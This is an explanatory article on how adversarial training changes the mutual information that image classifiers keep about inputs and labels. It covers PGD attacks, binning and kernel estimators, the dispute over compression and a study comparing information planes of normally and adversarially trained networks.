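# How adversarial training changes the information image classifiers keep about inputs and labels

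## Adversarial training, mutual information and the information plane

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to label images correctly even when someone has altered them to fool it. These classifiers are neural networks, made of layers that each turn the numbers they receive into new numbers, and the network ends by choosing one of a fixed set of labels. A layer's outputs for a given image are that layer's representation of the image, written T. Information theory can measure, in bits, how much information a representation keeps about the image and about its label. Researchers have used it to compare adversarially trained classifiers with classifiers that had only normal training, meaning training on unaltered images.

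### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly, and an altered copy that the network mislabels even though it looks identical to the human eye.

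Each experiment sets a limit, epsilon (ε), on the size of the perturbation, measured in a stated norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes may not exceed ε.

Such small changes work partly because their effects add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative shifts the sum by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the attacker can shift the sum by 3,072εm. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by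 only about 55εm if the weights are all equally large (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072).

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack during training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a normally trained network by changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%.

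The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a training set of N images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its label, δᵢ for the perturbation added to the image and 𝒮 for the set of perturbations within the limit. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbations that increase the loss most, and the outer minimisation trains the weights to keep the loss low under that attack. Setting every δᵢ to zero gives normal training.

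No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats one small step on an image x with label y:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the step size α sets how far every value moves. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range around the original image.

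On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack started from a random point within that limit and took seven steps of size 2. For example, a pixel value that was originally 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 105, which is within the limit. After the seventh step, training computes the loss on the altered image and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as normal training does with the original.

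The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack and to 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. With normal training, the wider of the two network designs in the study reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so robustness came with lower ordinary accuracy. Robustness also depends heavily on the attack, so calling a network "robust" means little without naming the attack and its limit. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step adversarial examples with a large limit, the networks overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

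### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before observing it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely classes have log₂10, or about 3.32 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

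$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

The second term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. Two versions matter for a classifier: input information, I(T;X), between a representation T and the image X, and label information, I(T;Y), between T and the true label Y.

A trained network usually contains no randomness, so the image fixes the representation completely and H(T|X) is zero. If the layer's outputs can take only finitely many values, input information then equals H(T), the entropy of the representation itself. (For continuous outputs it is generally infinite, and much of the trouble with estimating it begins there.)

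Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, built their analysis of deep networks on two properties of mutual information. One is the data processing inequality: processing a variable cannot add information about where it came from. Each layer computes its outputs from the layer before, so for any layer k and the one that follows it

$$I(T_{k+1};X) \le I(T_k;X) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(T_{k+1};Y) \le I(T_k;Y)$$

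A detail that one layer has lost is lost to every layer after it, unless the network has a connection that bypasses that layer.

Mutual information is also unchanged by any reversible transformation. For example, shuffling the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule makes the images unreadable to a person but removes no information. Measuring mutual information can therefore show that a detail is still present in a representation, but not whether the next layer could use it.

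### Four images on an information plane

Suppose a data set has four equally likely images, two of cats and two of dogs. The image has an entropy of 2 bits, and the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A representation that gives each image its own value has 2 bits of input information. It also has 1 bit of label information, because the image determines the label. If both cats instead share one value and both dogs share another, input information drops to 1 bit and label information stays at 1 bit.

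| What the representation does | Input information | Label information |
|---|---|---|
| Tells all four images apart | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Merges the cats, keeps the dogs apart | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Merges the images of each class | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Merges each cat with one of the dogs | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Merges all four images | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An information plane plots these pairs, with input information on the horizontal axis and label information on the vertical one. The representation that keeps all inputs distinct is at (2, 1). The one that merges each class is directly to its left, at (1, 1), because it discards one bit that is irrelevant to the label. Merging each cat with a dog gives (1, 0), which is the same amount of compression but useless for classification, so low input information alone doesn't make a representation good.

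Real networks can come close to the class-merging case. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks with on-off units, for which input information is finite. In one network they trained on MNIST, the last hidden layer's input information fell sharply within the first hundred epochs (passes through the training data) and ended only slightly above 3.32 bits. The digits had mostly collapsed onto ten patterns, one per class, and the network was 96.8% accurate.

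### The information bottleneck and the two phases of training

The idea that a good representation should sit far to the left and high up is older than deep learning's success with images. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of the relevant part of a signal. Their example was speech: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps the words. They proposed choosing the representation that minimises

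$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much a bit of label information is worth in bits of input information. At β = 0 the best choice is to map everything to a single point, and as β grows the best representation becomes more and more detailed.

In the four-image example with β = 2, telling all the images apart scores 2 − 2 = 0. Merging each class scores 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest and therefore best value in the table. When β is below 1, merging all four images scores best, because keeping one bit about the label lowers the score by less than the bit of input needed to carry it raises the score. Some later papers, including *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), attach β to the input term instead, so a larger β means more compression.

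Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training produces such representations even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require them. They used small fully connected networks with up to seven hidden layers and the tanh activation function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, each labeled as one of two classes. To estimate information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted the results over all 4,096 patterns. They repeated this with 50 different sets of random starting weights.

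The layers followed similar paths each time. Label information rose for the first few hundred epochs, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby identified with fitting the training data. Input information then fell slowly over thousands of epochs, which they called compression. They linked the transition to a change in the gradients that drive training. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its random scatter. After that, the scatter dominated, and the weights moved almost at random under the constraint that the training error stay low. They argued that this random movement erases input information that isn't needed to predict the labels, and they believed it to be largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a good deal of label information.

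The two-phase account, which led researchers to start plotting information planes, has not held up as a general law. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, found conflicting evidence across the literature and argued that the plots often show how tightly representations cluster instead of how much information they hold. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks and found that compression was common, but networks with more compressed representations were more accurate in some designs and less accurate in others.

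### What a robust classifier might discard

The bottleneck suggests the hypothesis that a classifier resists adversarial examples because it discards input detail that an attacker could exploit. Suppose the two cats differ in the fine texture of their fur. A representation that merges them has discarded that texture, so an attacker's changes to it should have no effect on later layers. If the representation keeps the texture, the changes reach those layers and may push the prediction towards "dog".

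The hypothesis makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that adversarial training lowers input information. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, directly compared standard and adversarial training and reported lower estimates of input information after adversarial training. The second claim is that lowering input information causes robustness. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained networks with a version of the bottleneck objective and reported significantly more robustness to adversarial examples. On MNIST, about 10 bits per image were enough for good performance.

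The causal claim does not follow from the definitions. Input information is an average over the images in a data set, and adversarial examples hardly ever arise naturally. A representation could map both cats to the same value, carry 1 bit of input information, and still change to the value for "dog" when an attacker slightly shifts a few thousand pixel values. A network can also discard too much information. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image. No attack can change those predictions, but they carry no information about the image or its label.

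Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, adjusted one image until its representation matched that of a different target image. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target, even for kinds of image absent from the training data, whereas with a normally trained network it often still looked like the starting image. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, pointed out that this seems to contradict the idea that a classifier has to discard whatever the task does not require, since it should then be impossible to reconstruct the image from what remains.

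## How mutual information is estimated inside a trained network

Being able to reconstruct an image from a representation suggests that the network kept much of the image, but doesn't measure how much in bits. Comparing two training methods in bits requires a value for input information. For an ordinary trained network, the true value is of little use because it is usually either infinite or the same for almost every set of weights. Published figures are estimates that depend heavily on how finely researchers choose to measure a layer's outputs.

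### Why the true value is infinite or constant

The information a representation T keeps about the input X is H(T) − H(T|X). If the network has no randomness and T can take only finitely many values, H(T|X) is zero, so this information equals H(T).

Continuous values behave differently. Their entropy is an integral over a probability density instead of a sum over probabilities, and it can be negative. Zhang and colleagues show the consequence by letting the representation of a given image spread evenly over a tiny interval of width Δ. The density inside the interval is 1/Δ, so

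$$H(T\mid X) = -\int_{\text{interval}} \frac{1}{\Delta}\log_2\frac{1}{\Delta}\,dt = \log_2 \Delta$$

At a width of 1/1024 this entropy is −10 bits, and each halving of the width lowers it by another bit. In a deterministic network the width is zero and the entropy is minus infinity, so subtracting it from a finite H(T) makes the input information infinite. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, and a single unit could in principle store a whole image in them.

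Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved more generally, in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, that if the distribution of inputs has a continuous part, input information is infinite for almost every choice of weights under many common activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, can be an exception. It can map whole regions of input to a single value, so input information may be finite.

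Each pixel value in a real image is a whole number from 0 to 255 rather than a continuous quantity, which makes input information finite but hardly more useful. A tanh network with almost any weights maps different images to different representations, so its input information equals the entropy of the images, whatever the network has learned. Similarly, when researchers treat a data set of N different images as the whole distribution, input information is log₂N unless two images map to exactly the same representation.

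Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, checked this on the small networks and 4,096 input patterns that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used. They measured the outputs at full machine precision, which distinguishes roughly 2³² levels per unit. Information in most layers stayed at log₂4096 = 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest, highest layers of the tanh network, near the very end, when outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer could no longer distinguish one output from another.

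Even an exact measurement of mutual information can miss a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, because it depends only on what the network does to inputs that occur in the data, and an attacker supplies inputs that normally don't. Amjad and Geiger describe two networks that give identical outputs on every input the data can contain, and so have identical input and label information. Between those inputs, one network's output changes gradually, while the other's jumps right beside the data, so a slight distortion can change its answer.

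### Binning

The simplest way to get a finite, informative number is to round. Binning divides each unit's output by a bin width λ and rounds down, so with λ = 0.5 a two-unit layer with outputs (0.2, 0.7) gets the pattern (0, 1). Two images with the same pattern then count as having the same representation. If pattern v occurs n(v) times among N images, the estimate is

$$\hat I(T;X) = \hat H(T) = -\sum_{v}\frac{n(v)}{N}\log_2\frac{n(v)}{N}$$

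Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five images. If three share one bin and the other two share another, the estimate is 0.97 bits. If each image has its own bin, the estimate is log₂5, or 2.32 bits.

For label information, one repeats the calculation within each class m, which has Nₘ images, and subtracts the weighted average:

$$\hat I(T;Y) = \hat H(T) - \sum_{m}\frac{N_m}{N}\,\hat H(T\mid Y=m)$$

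If the three images that share a bin are all the cats and the other two are all the dogs, the entropy within each class is zero, so the label information is also 0.97 bits.

Researchers have to choose the bins themselves, because the network computes with unrounded values. For tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Saxe and colleagues followed Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby in using 30 equal bins. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they trained the network, found the largest output it had produced at any point in training, and divided the range up to that value into 100 bins.

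Binning is unreliable in wide layers. With B bins per unit and d units there are Bᵈ possible patterns, so a layer of 120 units has about 10³⁶ even with two bins per unit. A few thousand images will almost all produce different patterns. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) used two bins per unit on a convolutional network with 10,000 MNIST images. The estimate of input information was about 13.3 bits, the entropy of 10,000 equally likely images, in every layer and at every epoch. If every pattern contains a single image, it also contains a single label, so the estimate of label information is also at its maximum, even for a network with random weights.

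### Kernel density estimation

The other common method adds imaginary noise. Instead of T, the researcher analyses T + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every unit. Given the image, the only remaining uncertainty comes from Z, whose entropy is known and finite, so the infinity disappears. Treating the N images as the whole distribution, T + Z is a mixture of N Gaussian clouds, one centred on each image's representation. The entropy of such a mixture has no simple formula, but there are upper and lower bounds on it, and these give

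$$\hat I(T;X) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log_2\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert t_j-t_k\rVert^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

Here tⱼ is the representation of image j. Setting γ = 1 gives the upper bound and γ = 4 the lower bound.

The exponential is a similarity score that is 1 when two representations coincide and close to 0 when they are many σ apart. For each image, the formula takes the negative logarithm of the image's average similarity to all N images (itself included). The estimate is the average of these values. If all the representations coincide, every score is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the images form ten tight, equally large clusters far from one another, each image is similar to a tenth of the data and the estimate is log₂10.

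Label information is again estimated by repeating the calculation within each class and subtracting the result from the overall value. Both values are bounds, so their difference is an estimate and is not guaranteed to be a bound.

Saxe and colleagues used σ² = 0.1 and added the noise only for the analysis, not while training or testing the network. Zhang and colleagues did the same when they compared normal and adversarial training, and they used binning as well as both kernel bounds.

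The data processing inequality, under which no layer can hold more information than the one before it, applies to true mutual information but not to these estimates, because the noise or rounding that the analyst applies to one layer is not passed on to the next. Geiger cites a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the third layer's binned information stayed below the fourth's throughout training. With two units, the third layer has fewer bins to spread the images over than the fourth, which has twelve.

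### What 5,000 images can show

Neither estimator can give more than log₂N bits for N images. In binning, N images can occupy at most N patterns. In the kernel formula, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its average similarity is at least 1/N and the negative logarithm of that average is at most log₂N. Zhang and colleagues fed 5,000 images into each network, which limits the estimates to 12.3 bits.

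An image can carry far more than 12.3 bits, the ceiling on this estimate with 5,000 images. An estimate near the ceiling means only that the method could tell nearly all the images apart. If two networks are both near it, their estimates can't show which network keeps more information. Each extra bit requires twice as many images, so doubling the ceiling to 24.6 bits would take 25 million images, whereas all of CIFAR-10 has 60,000.

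The limit on label information is lower and is set by the entropy of the labels, not the sample size. Ten balanced classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so no representation can hold more than that about the label. The kernel formula can't give a higher value either, because an image's average similarity to its own class is at most ten times its average similarity to the whole sample.

Label information also has a lower bound, which makes estimates of it easier to check. A classifier that labels 96.93% of images correctly, with ten balanced classes, must carry at least about 3 bits about the label. Geiger found a published kernel estimate of about 1 bit for the last layer of a network with that accuracy. The estimate had to be wrong, and he suggests that the assumed noise may have been too large or that there may have been too little data. Input information has no such check, so a similar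 error there could easily go unnoticed.

### Halving the activations

Both estimators measure distance on a fixed scale, so they can give different estimates for two networks just because one has larger activations. If two images have representations 2σ apart, their similarity with γ = 1 is e⁻², or 0.135. Each image's similarity to itself is 1, so its average similarity is (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568, and the estimate is −log₂0.568 = 0.82 bits. Halving every activation reduces the distance to σ, which raises the similarity to 0.607 and lowers the estimate to 0.32 bits. No information has been lost, since doubling the activations would restore the original representation exactly.

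| Distance between the two images | Lower bound (γ = 4) | Upper bound (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.09 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 2σ | 0.32 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 4σ | 0.82 bits | 1.00 bits |

Each lower bound in the table equals the upper bound in the row above, because switching from γ = 1 to γ = 4 has the same effect as halving the activations. Binning has the same weakness, since its estimate also depends on the scale of the activations. With a bin width of 0.5, outputs of 0.2 and 0.7 fall into different bins and give 1 bit, but halving them to 0.1 and 0.35 puts them in the same bin and gives 0 bits.

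A network's hidden activations can change scale without changing any prediction. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one hidden unit, where dividing the weight into that unit by some number c and multiplying the weight out of it by c leaves the output unchanged for every input. The same holds for a ReLU network with any positive c, if its biases are scaled to match. The estimated input information can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function and are equally robust.

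Training does produce differences in scale of this kind. Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, trained networks on MNIST with a hidden layer of only two units so they could plot the representations directly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the region that the images occupied shrank from about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7 during training. Without weight decay, it grew from about 45 by 36 to about 88 by 116. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 96.62% and 96.42%. Under a fixed bin width, the network with weight decay appeared to compress in its last two layers, while two of the three runs without it mostly showed expansion.

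Adversarial training could change the scale of activations, as weight decay does. Smaller activations would tend to lower both estimates of input information, and larger ones would tend to raise them, whether or not the network had discarded anything. A comparison of the two training methods should therefore measure activation size or use an estimator that adjusts for it.

Basirat and colleagues also tried the second option, setting each unit's bin width to a tenth of the range of its outputs over the data. Rescaling the layer then has no effect on the estimate. With adaptive bins, however, one image with an extreme output stretches the range and can push many other images into the same bin.

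### Alternatives for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer can have thousands of outputs, which is too many for counting patterns and makes densities very hard to estimate. Matrix-based Rényi entropy avoids both. One computes a similarity score for every pair of images, as in the kernel formula, and arranges the scores in an N-by-N matrix. Dividing the matrix by N makes its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities:

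$$S_\alpha(A) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\alpha}$$

A is the scaled matrix, and α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much the large eigenvalues count. If all the images coincide, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the entropy is zero. If they are all far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log₂N. To estimate mutual information, one builds a second matrix B from the input images or the labels, multiplies A and B entry by entry and rescales the product. The entropy of the rescaled product is the joint entropy, S(A,B), and the mutual information estimate is S(A) + S(B) − S(A,B).

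The size of the matrix depends on the number of images, not the number of units, which makes the method attractive for wide layers. However, the estimate still can't exceed log₂N bits, and it still depends on the scale of the activations if the kernel width is fixed. With α = 2, halving the activations in the two-image example above lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.55 bits. Results from studies using such kernel matrices are also inconsistent. According to Geiger's survey, Yu and colleagues saw no compression in a convolutional network with sigmoid units, while Wickstrøm and colleagues got mixed results across several designs. In the latter study, the final layer's estimated label information exceeded its estimated input information, which is impossible for the true quantities.

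Another approach, used in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), is to train encoders that reduce each image and each layer's output to four numbers, then estimate the mutual information between these short codes. In a noisy convolutional network trained on MNIST, there was no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of times the estimate rose and fell seemed to vary from layer to layer. The estimate omits any information the encoders discard, so it also depends on a tool outside the network.

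### The dispute over compression

The argument about whether training compresses representations depended largely on these choices. Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the rise and fall of information about the input in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh networks. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the binned estimate rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks on MNIST, measured with the kernel method, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

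A single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies an activation function shows how that function affects the binned estimate of mutual information. While the weight is small, a tanh unit is almost linear, and increasing the weight spreads its outputs over more bins, which raises the estimate. Once the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the estimate drops towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half the inputs but spreads the other half over more bins as the weight grows, so its estimate keeps rising. Weights usually grow during training, and this growth is enough to produce apparent compression with tanh but not with ReLU.

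The measured compression also depended heavily on where the bins were placed. When Saxe and colleagues took the same tanh network and packed the bins more tightly near −1 and 1, where its outputs gather, compression vanished in most layers, although the network had not changed.

They also found little support for the rest of the two-phase account. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each training step used the whole data set, even though this removes the random scatter that was supposed to cause compression. Some networks overfitted despite compressing, and others generalised well without compressing.

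In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on robustness, a linear network received 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's information about the whole input showed no compression, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. A network can therefore discard task-irrelevant information while its total information about the input increases, and measuring only the total would miss this.

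*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the estimator's bins or noise to the size of the activations. According to Geiger's summary, it found compression in some ReLU networks, depending on their starting weights, but not on average. ReLU networks trained with weight decay did compress.

Goldfeld and colleagues removed the ambiguity by making Gaussian noise part of the network. They added it to every hidden unit during both training and use, so that input information was finite and the data processing inequality held. A convolutional network on MNIST made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and about 2,200 at 0.5. Accurate estimates still required many samples. For one small network, they calculated that they needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits), but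 they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

In these noisy networks, information about the input fell when representations of images from the same class clustered together, because the noise then made them harder to tell apart. A penalty that stopped the tanh units from saturating prevented both the clustering and the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier binned measurements on deterministic networks had detected the same clustering, not true compression, which is impossible in those networks.

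In his review, Geiger argues that such compression, which he calls geometric, can explain most of the drops that binning and kernel methods detect. He also warns that results from different estimators can't confirm or contradict each other, because their plots show different quantities under the same axis labels. On this view, a lower estimate for an adversarially trained network is mainly evidence about the geometry of its representations.

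### Clustering and information can come apart

If clustering and true input information at least rose and fell together, the estimates could stand in for the real quantity. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, using about 500 trained models. The models covered eight combinations of network and data set, with four image data sets and one of news articles. Every model had noise built in, so its input information was finite. The measurements describe the finished models, not how they changed during training.

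Half of the combinations used a conditional entropy bottleneck. These networks learn how much Gaussian noise to add to each image's representation, and their training objective penalises information about the input beyond what the label accounts for. Adilova and colleagues trained five models at each of seven weights on correct classification, ranging from 2 to 1,000. As their estimate, they used the upper bound on the penalised information that the objective already contains.

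The other half used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each output by random noise with an average of 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that this makes input information finite for a broad class of activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid. An earlier proof covered ReLU. They kept the noise fixed and varied a term in the objective that encouraged or discouraged clustering. To estimate input information, they trained one model to predict the overall distribution of representations and another to predict the distribution given the image, then subtracted the second model's entropy from the first's.

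The clustering score compares the variance within classes with the squared distance between class centres, so a low score means tight, well-separated clusters. If tighter clusters went with less information about the input, the score would correlate positively with that information.

The rank correlation was mostly negative. For the bottleneck networks, it was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data, so models with tighter clusters tended to hold more input information. For the dropout networks, it was weaker, at −0.46 on training data.

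A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the images of each class spread around a centre in two dimensions with variance s², and the network then adds noise with variance n². The input information beyond the label is

$$I(T;X\mid Y) = \log_2\left(1+\frac{s^2}{n^2}\right)$$

When the two variances are equal, the mutual information is 1 bit. Quadrupling the noise variance reduces it to 0.32 bits and loosens the clusters. Cutting the spread variance to a quarter instead also gives 0.32 bits, but tightens the clusters. Cutting both variances to a quarter tightens the clusters and leaves the information at 1 bit.

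Goldfeld and colleagues held the noise fixed while the spread changed, so clustering and compression occurred together in their networks. A bottleneck network can change its own noise, and adding more lowers the mutual information but blurs the clusters. Neither clustering nor mutual information can therefore be used to measure the other when two training methods may affect both spread and noise.

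The direction of the link wasn't stable either. In the dropout experiments, the correlation was −0.54 for one set of models on CIFAR-100, but 0.27 and 0.37 for two sets on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Adilova and colleagues suggest that how well a model generalises may drive both quantities, since the three sets ranged from underfitting to overfitting. That remains a conjecture, because the CIFAR-100 set also used a different network and different data.

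The dropout figures are also uncertain because both entropies in the subtraction are overestimates. The difference could therefore be too high or too low, although Adilova and colleagues argue that it will usually be too low. They tried two other estimators on one network and dataset. One gave similar results apart from two outliers, and the other barely converged.

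## Information planes of normally and adversarially trained networks

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two training methods. They traced an information plane for five layers of a network during normal training and of a network with the same design during adversarial training. Adversarial training ended with lower estimates of both input information and label information. This fits the idea that a robust network keeps less of the image, but the estimates could also be lower because the network learned the task less well or had smaller activations.

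### The networks and the attacks

The comparison covered three data sets with ten classes each. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers, which slide filters across the image, and three fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they used a small WideResNet, a network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. STL-10 has larger colour photographs than CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 training images. LeNet-5 reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST, and the WideResNet reached over 85% on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

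| Data set | Network | Image size | Perturbation limit | PGD step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 28 × 28, grey | 45/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 | 2/255 |
| STL-10 | WideResNet | 96 × 96, colour | 4/255 | 2/255 |

The attack used seven PGD steps in every case. Both kinds of training ran for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was halved at epochs 20 and 60.

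At each epoch, Zhang and colleagues fed 5,000 images into the network and recorded the outputs of five layers. They did this with both unaltered and attacked images. In LeNet-5, the five layers were the whole network. In the WideResNet, they were four convolutional layers and the final layer, which has one output per class. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues calculated a binned estimate and the upper and lower kernel bounds.

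### Later and lower curves

In the adversarially trained networks, information about both inputs and labels rose later in training and finished lower than in the normally trained ones, for clean and attacked images alike. Zhang and colleagues published this result only as plots, without numbers for the size of the gap, and they don't report repeating the training from different starting weights. It is therefore hard to know whether the gap is large compared with the difference between two runs of the same method.

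The paths varied a lot. With normal training on CIFAR-10, both estimates grew in all five layers, whereas with adversarial training the trend depended on the layer. On STL-10, the estimates rose in some layers, such as the first and fifth, and had no clear direction in others. A layer with an unclear path may still have learned something. Geiger points out that label information has to rise at some stage for a network to classify well, but an estimate of it may not show the rise.

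Clean and attacked images produced nearly the same curves when everything else was equal, which makes it hard to judge robustness from an information plane. PGD makes a normally trained network give wrong answers but hardly changes its position on the plane, because an attack can change the answer while leaving the classes distinguishable.

Zhang and colleagues almost never saw a compression phase. Saxe and colleagues had already found that ReLU networks usually don't show one under these estimators, so its absence probably has little to do with adversarial training. The choice of images may also matter. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) found compression mostly after the point where early stopping would have ended training, and mostly on training data, so estimates made on test images would be less likely to show it.

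The missing compression phase matters for the bottleneck explanation of robustness, in which a robust network takes in detail and then discards what the label doesn't require. The measured gap between normally and adversarially trained networks came mostly from a smaller rise in the adversarially trained networks' information estimates, which showed little sign of falling later.

The estimates did not always show the data processing inequality either, so a later layer could appear to hold more information than an earlier one. The WideResNet's shortcuts are one possible reason, and layer width is another. On CIFAR-10 the first convolutional layer has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 outputs and the final layer has ten. Suppose that two images differ by 0.05 in every output. With γ = 1 and the noise variance of 0.1 that Saxe and colleagues used, the kernel formula gives the pair a similarity of 0.88 in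 the final layer, where it treats the images as almost identical. In the first layer the similarity is e⁻²⁰⁵, so the formula treats them as completely distinct.

If a wide layer separates nearly all the images under both training methods, the 12.3-bit ceiling also hides any real difference between the methods. The estimates grew in every layer during normal training on CIFAR-10, which suggests they weren't at the ceiling the whole time. But Zhang and colleagues don't state their noise variance or bin width, so readers can't work out which layers were close to it.

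### Whether the robust networks keep less

The bottleneck hypothesis predicts that a robust network will sit further left on the information plane at about the same height, with less input information and as much label information as before. What Zhang and colleagues found was a move to the left and down. That matters because label information is part of input information. Since the representation depends only on the image,

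$$I(T;X) = I(T;Y) + I(T;X\mid Y)$$

The last term is information about the image beyond its label, such as which cat a picture shows. Suppose a normally trained network has 9 bits of input information, 3 of which are about the label, and an adversarially trained one has 8, 2 of which are about the label. Both have 6 bits beyond the label, so the adversarially trained network has lost one bit of label information and no irrelevant detail.

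The second term would have to fall to support the hypothesis. Both estimators calculate it as an intermediate step, as the average entropy within each class, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it separately. Their published script for a later experiment with distorted images, *MI_flow_in_forward.py*, can plot the entropy within each class, but this option is switched off.

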